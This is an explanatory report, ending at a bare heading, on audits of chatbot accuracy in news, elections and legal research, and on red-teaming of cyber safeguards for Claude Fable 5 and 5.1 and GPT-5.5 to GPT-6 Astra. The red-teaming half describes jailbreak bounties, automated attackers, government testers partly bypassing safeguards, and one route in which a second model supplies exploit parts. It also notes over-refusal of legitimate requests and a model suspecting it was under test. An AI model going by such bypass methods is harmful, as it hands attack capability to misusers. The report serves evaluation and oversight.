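In May and June 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organisers chose 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", without regard to difficulty (EBU and BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). Broadcasters from 18 countries put the questions to each assistant in 14 languages, and 271 of their journalists judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

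The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Besides inaccuracies, these issues included missing context, opinion presented as fact and missing sources, so the 45% isn't a hallucination rate. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, appeared in 20% of answers, and significant sourcing problems in 31%.

Across all types of issue combined, Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Nearly all of the difference came from sourcing, since all four had significant inaccuracies in 18% to 22% of answers. Gemini's statements were about as accurate as the others', but readers would have had more trouble checking them.

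The judges worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU (2025) is pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity. These interests are a reason to look at the examples as well as the totals, and many of the examples are easy to verify. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. Assistants did worst on stories that were still changing, such as the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and best on settled facts, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

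The BBC had run a smaller test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, more than chance would easily explain. The fall in significant inaccuracies, from 31% to 25%, could be chance. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants, which may have made the improvement look smaller, while the second probably had fewer questions about developing stories, which may have made it look larger.

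The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It called for stronger AI governance in July 2026, and the trade site Advanced Television's report on that call, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still relied on the 2025 figures.

Chatbots did much better in a test from February 2026. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC articles in six languages. Six chatbots answered them with web search on, and a program scored the 12,600 answers. Four of the six chose the right option more than 90% of the time.

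An answer counted as wrong only if the chatbot chose the wrong option, so invented details elsewhere in the answer were not counted. The options also helped the chatbots, as accuracy fell by 16% to 17% on average when the researchers removed the options from one day's questions and had three language models grade the replies. BBC articles are also easy to find online, so the results would probably be worse for a less prominent news source.

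The study is most useful for showing where search fails as a safeguard. More than 70% of the errors occurred because a chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant source. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always extracted the right answer. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Small false details in a question lowered accuracy more, to between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

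In *Introducing NewsBench*, the evaluation company Forum AI describes a larger audit of complete answers. It gave 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and collected 12,542 answers. It graded them with AI judges that it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, such as a wrong date or a stock price that was off by a few dollars.

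Forum AI opens its announcement by reporting a 90% chance that an answer about the US midterm elections is materially flawed. That figure counts partisan slant and citations of foreign state media as well as factual errors. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the election answers had a factual error. This figure depends on judges that disagreed with the experts 14% of the time, so the true error rate could be well below 36% if many of the disagreements were false alarms.

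### Questions based on false stories

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false stories that are spreading online. For each round, its researchers choose ten false claims and write several prompts about each. In *AI False Claims Monitor*, Talbot and Olson (2025) reported on 330 answers from 11 chatbots, 30 from each. They counted a failure whether a chatbot repeated the false claim or didn't answer.

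The best-known result, from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), is that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. But NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported 20% for July 2025, so comparing that month with August 2024 would have shown almost no change. Each month's sample of ten claims is small, and some months' claims are probably harder to recognise as false than others.

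Part of the increase came from chatbots answering more often. The EBU and BBC report cites NewsGuard's finding that the share of questions chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero over the same year. Among the questions they answered, the share of responses with false claims rose from about 26% (18 out of 69) in August 2024 to 35%. That rise is a little over half the headline increase in percentage points.

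The January 2026 edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than 28%. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May, but its public page for that round gives no rate, and readers have to submit their details to get the report.

These rates measure resistance to misinformation and can't be applied to ordinary questions, most of which don't involve a false story. They also lack a comparison with search engines, which might mislead people as well. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) provides that comparison. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

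NPR's journalists compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact checks. They counted a chatbot's answer as a success only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the chatbots' answers met this standard. To compare chatbots with search, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge the story. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

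Google objected that such queries are rare and that many "failed" responses contained useful context and links. The first point is right, and it applies to NewsGuard's other audits too. The second depends on whether people read far enough to find the context. When NPR asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

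### Voting, benefits and other practical questions

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, examined chatbots' answers to questions about voting in the US midterms. ISD judged that 12% of the answers could meaningfully mislead people and affect their ability to vote. For example, Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Another 16% of the answers were accurate but left out something important, such as a deadline. ISD reported the two groups separately, so readers can decide whether to count omissions as errors.

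Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also measured consistency in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. It asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some answers gave outdated figures as current, or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Someone who relied on such an answer could miss a payment they were entitled to.

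In medicine, Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that 30% to 50% of the statements in chatbots' answers may lack adequate support from the sources the chatbots cited. An unsupported statement can still be true, so these figures don't measure how much of the medical advice was wrong.

The most accurate product differs between audits. The NewsGuard results for individual chatbots in this table come from Euronews (2025), and the other rows use each organisation's published figures.

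| Audit and measure | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025: repeated a false claim | 40% | 10% | 17% | – |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026: chose a wrong option | 15% | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| Forum AI, May 2026: at least one factual error | 9% | 41% | 25% | 43% |
| ISD, September 2026: not accurate, specific and complete | 11% | 36% | 16% | 34% |

ChatGPT did worst in the first two audits and best in the last two, while Claude went from best to third or worse. The models changed between audits. For example, Suzgun and colleagues tested GPT-5, and ISD tested GPT-5.5. The audits also measured different things. Claude had the best average source quality in Forum AI's audit, but more than four in ten of its answers contained a factual error. Some samples are also small. If NewsGuard used 30 prompts per chatbot in August, as it had in June, Claude's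 10% represents three answers. A developer that wanted to advertise its assistant as the most accurate could probably find an audit to support the claim.

### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

Legal research tools offer the clearest comparison of a hallucination claim with a measurement. LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" from Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's AI-Assisted Research tool. A Stanford-led study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), tested both products in spring 2024 and reported that neither company had published evidence for its claim.

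The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they couldn't later pick the ones that produced errors. They took 40 unchanged from a legal benchmark and a bar-exam course, and wrote or adapted the rest. The full set had 80 general research questions, 70 about differences between courts or recent changes in the law, 30 asking for simple facts about cases, and 22 containing a false premise.

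The researchers put every question to Lexis+ AI, AI-Assisted Research, GPT-4 without search, and Ask Practical Law AI, a narrower Thomson Reuters tool that searches articles by the company's own lawyers. Three people with legal expertise scored the answers by hand. A fourth, who hadn't seen their scores, checked 48 of the answers and agreed with them 85% of the time.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. A refusal, or a correct answer without citations, counted as incomplete.

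Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's review *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The specialised products therefore hallucinated less than GPT-4, but their rates were not "nearly zero". The comparison may overstate their advantage, because GPT-4 had no documents to consult and the researchers had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

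Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, the same rate as Lexis+ AI, but gave incomplete answers to 62%. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about one in five for Lexis+ AI.

Length accounts for part of Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for errors. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and kept the same error rate per word, about 26% of them would have contained a hallucination. That would explain roughly half of the difference between the two products.

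The vendors could defend their claims by defining hallucination more narrowly. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another applied it to any plausible but completely false response. Magesh and colleagues accept that LexisNexis' promise may be true in the sense that its links lead to real documents. But a tool that cited the school segregation case *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also meet that standard, even though most of its citations would be irrelevant.

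The narrow definition isn't much use to a lawyer. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided. In some answers, Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what a court had held. A lawyer can discover an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read the decision to find these errors.

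A fairer objection concerned the choice of products. Thomson Reuters hadn't made AI-Assisted Research generally available for research, so the first version of the study compared Lexis+ AI only with the narrower Practical Law tool. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the researchers' own summary, reports that they added AI-Assisted Research on 30 May 2024. This made the comparison fairer but gave Thomson Reuters a worse result.

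The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions and less accurate on the kinds of question that lawyers usually ask, so trick questions did not inflate the rates. Sampling error is about five to seven percentage points either way, which is small enough to rule out a rate near zero for any of the products.

The age of the results is a bigger limitation. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. The same article discusses a court case in which someone apparently used such a tool after August 2025. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2026 federal appeals decision, *United States v. Farris*, to support its statement that legal systems with retrieval still hallucinate. Court cases can show that the problem persists, but not whether the rate is now 17% or 1%. Newer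 tests such as Artificial Analysis' version of the Harvey legal benchmark compare models on legal work, so they don't measure the answers Westlaw or Lexis subscribers get today.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions about hallucinated material, usually citations of cases that don't exist. The list includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, but not if only an opponent alleged it. It also includes a few decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. On 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

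Charlotin's list had 212 cases in July 2025, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list (Jones, 2025), and 1,545 on 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (TinyApps, 2026). Charlotin added about four cases a day between those dates and about five a day from June to October.

This growth doesn't show that assistants have become less accurate. If courts first found invented citations in 200 of 100,000 AI-assisted filings, and later in 2,000 of two million, the count would be ten times higher but the rate would have halved, from 0.2% to 0.1%. Judges may also have become better at noticing invented citations.

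Nobody knows how many court filings are AI-assisted, but the number is probably large. In November 2026, Stanford HAI highlighted research on civil lawsuits filed this year in two California counties. More than a third of the lawsuits, excluding debt-collection cases, showed signs of AI use. Such signs are uncertain, and according to another Stanford article from the same week, it is hard to prove that AI is flooding the courts.

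The count of errors is incomplete too. Charlotin doesn't try to track every fake citation, and a lawyer who catches one before filing leaves no public record of it. Each case also involves a person who failed to check the output, so the list measures carelessness as well as hallucination. The list is good evidence that warnings and sanctions haven't stopped people from submitting invented cases. But a vendor can't cite its absence from the list as evidence of accuracy, because its product may have few users or careful ones.

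Developers are better placed to calculate a rate because they can sample conversations from all their traffic, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT. A rate of false statements measured this way would be more useful than a count of incidents, if the developer also explained how it identified the false statements.

### Why audits can find more errors than benchmarks

Many of these rates are higher than those on hallucination benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, gave wrong answers to 12% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, while Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in a third of Westlaw's answers. One reason is that auditors usually judge a whole answer, which may contain many claims, while benchmarks often ask for one fact. A Washington University in St. Louis study cited by NPR found that the cited sources failed to support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews.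 If unsupported claims were spread at random, 44% of overviews with five claims would contain at least one, so the same product could have an error rate of 11% when measured by claim or 44% when measured by overview.

Broader definitions of error produce higher rates. The headline figure in the EBU and BBC study is 45%. It would fall to 20% if only significant inaccuracies counted, and rise to 81% if every minor issue were included.

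Auditors also often choose subjects they expect assistants to struggle with, such as propaganda, breaking news or unsettled law. This is reasonable when errors there would do a lot of harm, but the results overstate how often the product fails on everyday questions. Even among the EBU and BBC's ordinary news questions, the share of answers with significant issues other than sourcing ranged from 9% for the World Cup question to 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?"

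Finally, manual audits take months, and the products change in the meantime. The free version of ChatGPT that journalists tested in mid-2025 ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced with a basic version of GPT-5 by the time the report came out. The legal tools date from 2024, and even ISD's audit of September 2026 predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Newer models may well do better, but Suzgun and colleagues found that most errors began with the search, which suggests that a better model alone won't remove them.

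## Red-teaming arranged by the developer

Auditors can find false statements by asking ordinary questions, but testing a safeguard against misuse requires people who are trying to defeat it. Before a launch, only the developer can arrange this, because nobody else has the product. The developer can offer rewards for jailbreaks, build an automated attacker, hire specialist firms or invite a government laboratory. Anthropic did all four with Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the attackers' results ranged from no success to a partial bypass within hours.

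### Eight tests of Claude Fable 5

Most of the testers used the same set of realistic tasks, which included exploiting software flaws, creating ransomware and taking over a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. So if testers couldn't get Fable 5 to complete one, the safeguards were the likely reason, since the model had more than enough skill.

Instead of Fable 5 itself, many testers attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The safeguards weren't identical because Anthropic has to train a separate probe for each model.

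| Test | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 stand-in | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 stand-in | About ten days, plus earlier work | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
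| 10a Labs | Probably the stand-in | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 stand-in | Not stated | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful request answered |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single requests, then some steps of longer tasks |

### The two bounties

The security company Gray Swan ran the bounties with Anthropic. Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 attempts in the public bounty took about 1,000 hours in total. That averages 36 seconds each, so most were probably quick tries or small variations on earlier ones. Anthropic doesn't give the number of participants. A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person, but if a thousand people had spent an hour each, none would have worked as long as the UK institute did before its first success. Both successful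 jailbreaks were on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses.

The private bounty used the real Fable 5. By the rule of three, a run of 2,000 failed submissions is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.15%, or higher if the same people submitted repeatedly. The verification requirement and the programme's short length limited the number of submissions. The challenge was so difficult that Anthropic worried participants would lose interest, and it continued the programme as work paid by the hour. The change makes sense because people who see no prospect of a reward tend to stop trying, so the lack of winners in a bounty may partly reflect discouragement.

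Participants in both bounties worked on Gray Swan's testing site and had no access to the API, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Any paying customer could use the API from launch day, so in this respect the participants had weaker tools than a real attacker would have.

### The automated attacker

Anthropic's own attacker didn't have these handicaps. It was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals, and it could back up and try again after being blocked. Anthropic reports that the attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its normal safeguards, and got Fable 5 to complete 5%.

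The Opus results are the kind of positive control Kaur recommends, because they confirm that the attacker can succeed when safeguards are weaker. The bounties had no such control, so nobody knows how many jailbreaks the same participants would have found in a system with a known gap.

The 5% may still be too favourable. Anthropic built the attacker as part of its work on the classifiers, which it trained partly on attacks from automated red-teamers, so Fable 5's safeguards had probably been exposed to similar attacks. The attacker was also a less capable model than its target. Anthropic considers the remaining 5% unimportant because some of the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses, but it doesn't say whether those were the tasks that the attacker completed.

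### The hired firms

Trajectory Labs came closest to a serious break. It found a way to make the stand-in exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, one of the harder tasks Anthropic wanted to prevent. The firm had developed its approach against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. That roughly fits Anthropic's expectation that the classifiers would withstand several days of attack by top experts. Trajectory Labs then spent about five more days on a published attack method. It got answers to some single requests and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

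The other two named firms found less. 10a Labs spent its 20 hours on one task, creating ransomware, and failed. Its failure is weak evidence for a claim about several days of attack on many tasks. ALICE found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it couldn't get the stand-in to complete any of the tasks.

Fable 5 complied with none of the unnamed partner's harmful single requests, whether or not the partner used one of 30 public jailbreaks, and the partner rated the safeguards the most robust it had tested. The UK institute, however, got answers to single requests within hours by developing a new jailbreak. The two results are compatible because public jailbreaks are the easiest for a developer to prepare for. Testing with known jailbreaks is a useful check on whether a developer has kept up with them, but it can't show how long a new one would take to find.

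### The UK institute's interim result

The AI Security Institute tested the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards, using manual and automated methods and the help of cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that produced answers to single offensive questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task with tools, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still improving the attack when Anthropic launched the product, and the institute described its findings as interim.

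A jailbreak that reliably unlocked long tasks could give an unskilled attacker much of the model's ability to attack networks, while answers to single questions would leave the attacker with most of the work. The institute tested that ability separately by having early versions of Mythos 5, the same model without these safeguards, attack a simulated company network. The model completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. The institute judged that it could attack small, weakly protected networks if it already had a way in, though nobody was defending the simulated one.

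### The headline and the caveats

In a launch statement quoted by IT Pro, Anthropic said that its bounty had produced "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing" and that outside red-teamers had found none either. The system card gives a less precise figure, "on the order of 1,000 hours", for the public bounty, in which participants attacked the stand-in. CyberScoop noted that the announcement didn't specify whether testers had found partial jailbreaks, but the system card reports several.

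The headline is true under Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak, which must unblock most or all cyber tasks. The UK institute's jailbreak worked on questions in more than one area of offensive security, but it didn't reliably unlock long tasks. The headline omits that the institute's government team had partly bypassed the finished safeguards in about two days and was still making progress.

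Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the institute's statement and for listing the weaknesses of its own tests, including the stand-in, the lack of API access and the short private bounty. In the card, Anthropic describes breaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in June for long, automated attacks, but it was too strong for single questions, where the institute needed only hours to break the safeguards. All these results are for the launch version, which Anthropic changed within weeks, after a bypass report that it reviewed with Amazon and the US government.

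### Fable 5.1 and a new standard

By September, Anthropic had a different headline. It reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, using a scale that it had proposed because Anthropic saw no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. The scale has four parts:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
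- how much human effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain the jailbreak

Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that adds a lot to an attacker's abilities. A universal jailbreak that only a few experts could find might therefore rank lower. The severity scale is a better guide to danger than universality alone, but "no critical jailbreak" is a weaker claim than "no universal jailbreak", and it does not show how many jailbreaks testers found at the next level down.

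Anthropic also improved its automated test. It removed two tasks and added seven, tightened the checks for cheating by the attacker, and ran the test eight times per model. The new scores therefore can't be compared with the 5% from June, but Anthropic retested Fable 5 on the new version and found Fable 5.1 about as robust.

This time the hired firms attacked the new model itself. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that Fable 5.1 had done only what its policy allows in response to each request. Four of the 11 sessions still ended with a working exploit because a second, less capable model supplied the critical parts.

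Whether those four count as failures depends on what the safeguard is for. An attacker doesn't care which model wrote which part. But if the weaker model could have built the exploit by itself, Fable 5.1 added nothing, and the safeguard worked. Anthropic says less capable models would do about as well unaided, but presents this only as an expectation. Giving the weaker model the same tasks, testers and time would settle the matter.

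The other tests found fewer problems. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 dual-use questions. By the rule of three, the result for harmful questions is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. In 24 further scenarios with known flaws, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws, which the policy allows, but not to write a working exploit.

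Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Each model needs its own probe, so the results for Fable 5.1 are only indirect evidence about Fable 5.2, even if the rest of the classifier system is similar.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The UK institute had more success against OpenAI's models. It developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including in multi-step tasks with tools. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

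GPT-5.6 followed in July 2026. The institute and OpenAI tested its safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs after each. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, without appearing to make it less capable.

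By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. If each repair stops one jailbreak but leaves the underlying weakness, the number of repairs is poor evidence of progress. An increase in the time testers need to find each new jailbreak would be better evidence, but OpenAI didn't publish those times.

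OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its other safeguards, including account bans, can interrupt the chain even if one step succeeds. The argument is reasonable in principle, but the institute's jailbreaks covered long tasks as well as single steps, so preventing harm depends largely on OpenAI noticing and banning an attacker in time.

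OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, equivalent to running one such chip for about 80 years. It tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, the test in which a model reproduces known software flaws:

| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
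| Jailbreak, improved safeguards | 0% |

A jailbreak can degrade a model's abilities so badly that it can't do the task. The first two rows show that this jailbreak left them almost intact, so the fall to 10% and then to 0% came from the safeguards. But the 0% covers only one attack, which OpenAI had already studied.

Four private firms also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch, but doesn't say how many there were. In another internal test, OpenAI's misuse monitor caught 80.6% of deliberately difficult cybersecurity examples, compared with 94.8% in biology. The monitor probably does better on ordinary traffic, which is easier, but a skilled attacker would also choose difficult cases.

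The summary at the front of the GPT-5.6 card has the same weakness as Anthropic's headline. OpenAI's list of the six most important things to know includes the company's repairs and the 700,000 hours of automated testing, but leaves out the institute's success in every round. That finding appears more than 70 pages later.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how OpenAI measured the refusal rates on cyber jailbreaks that it had announced two days earlier, 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, then tested Astra and Sol on those prompts without the product's classifiers and other safeguards. The 95% confidence intervals, 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, suggest that there were roughly 350 prompts.

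The comparison exaggerates Astra's improvement because OpenAI built the set from attacks aimed at earlier models. For example, in one biology category, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores don't represent their behaviour in real use. A fairer comparison would include an equal number of prompts that attackers developed against Astra.

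OpenAI did take one precaution against a misleadingly high score. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that it hadn't used to produce training data. A large gap between the scores on the two halves would suggest that Astra had only learned to recognise familiar attacks, but the published figure combines the two scores.

A high refusal rate can also come from refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 87.5% on the same cyber prompts, above the more capable GPT-6 Sol's 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

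OpenAI ran a second test that better represents a persistent attacker. The attackers change their approach in response to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it resists all of a fixed number of attempts. Astra again did better than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those used in its training.

OpenAI then tested Astra with its safeguards on. Jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. A search for new jailbreaks found some that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could see the model's reasoning and the private safeguard policies, which makes jailbreaks easier to find.

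Four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that the policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work, as measured on ExploitBench. The firms may have found lesser jailbreaks that did not count. The internal discoveries suggest that the firms' result reflects limits on their access or time as well as the strength of the safeguards.

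The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also blocked more of the harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%.

The card lists no test of Astra's safeguards by the UK institute. This is a significant gap, because the institute had broken the previous model's safeguards in every round, and OpenAI judged Astra to be considerably more dangerous if misused. Better training may well have made Astra harder to jailbreak, but the institute, which has the strongest record of breaking OpenAI's safeguards, hasn't publicly confirmed it.

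### Why times to jailbreak can't rank models

In its statement on Fable 5, the institute warned that the time it took was not a measure of how the model's safeguards compared with others, because it had worked on a compressed schedule and had to adapt its methods to long tasks with tools. The reported times of six hours for GPT-5.5, "within hours" for GPT-5.6 and more than two days for Fable 5 are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the models' safeguards.

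The times also have different end points. Six hours of work produced a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every query supplied, including in multi-step tasks. The few hours spent on Fable 5 produced answers to single questions. Fable 5 may look no stronger than GPT-5.5 if we compare the time to the first harmful answer, but testers had not yet made it comply reliably in long tasks when the institute reported.

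Access also affects how long it takes to break the safeguards. When testing GPT-5.6, the institute could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the safety monitor's reasoning, and could see immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker has none of this information and would probably need longer. Testers with less information about another product might take longer to break it even if its safeguards were weaker.

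Experience also affects how long an attack takes. Trajectory Labs spent five days on Fable 5's launch safeguards, but that doesn't include the time it had already spent developing its approach, so someone starting from nothing would have needed longer. Reports also seldom include the amount of computing used or the number of people involved, so "two days" could mean two days of work by one person or by a team of ten.

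Even for a single model, the time needed to jailbreak it depends on the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker puts the time at about five hours for certain biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful categories. Developers concentrate their strongest safeguards on a few subjects, so the time for one of those subjects can't be applied to the whole product.

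A fair comparison would need testers of equal skill, with the same access, tasks and definition of success. The AI Security Institute comes nearest to this when it compares models it has tested itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. A difference that large is good evidence of real progress in those areas, even if the exact ratio is uncertain. The institute also reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

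### Access and independence

Unlike outsiders, invited testers can work before launch, when the developer can still change the safeguards easily, and can find out why an attack failed. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had given the UK institute models at several stages of development, early safeguards, classifier data and internal security information, and had used the findings to change its defences. When testers have this kind of access, their failure to break the safeguards is more convincing, but a successful jailbreak may overstate what a criminal could do, at least at first.

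The developer controls much of the test. It chooses the product version and the start date, and can launch before the testers have finished, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It may also decide which findings count. Anthropic reviewed Trajectory Labs' 11 possible breaks, and OpenAI set the criteria for judging jailbreaks of Astra, which none met. Both companies may have judged correctly, but readers can't check because they have only the developers' summaries.

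OpenAI values its long relationships with its testers because they learn its systems and become better at attacking them. But a private firm that hopes for another contract also has a financial reason not to embarrass its client. An unnamed partner is even harder to evaluate, since readers can't check its record or ask how it chose its requests.

The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't depend on the developers for income. Anthropic and OpenAI published its results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which were the most unfavourable in each model's system card. But the institute describes its work with both companies as voluntary, so either company can end it.

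In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. According to Kelly (2026) in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time it had left the institute out. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. Ticong points out that the institute had been able to test Mythos 5 even though that model was also restricted to selected American organisations, so the restriction on Mythos 5.1 doesn't by itself explain the change.

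Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) describes reports later that month that neither company would give the institute access to its next models. Any break with Anthropic was partial or brief, because the institute later published results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. But those results covered the model's own behaviour and its suspicion that it was being tested, not whether a user can get past Fable 5.2's cyber safeguards.

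## Comparisons run by outside testers

Each developer arranges its own tests, so readers can't use the results to rank one company's safeguards against another's. Outside testers have less access than invited testers, but they can try the same attacks on every product and publish the results without anyone's permission.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

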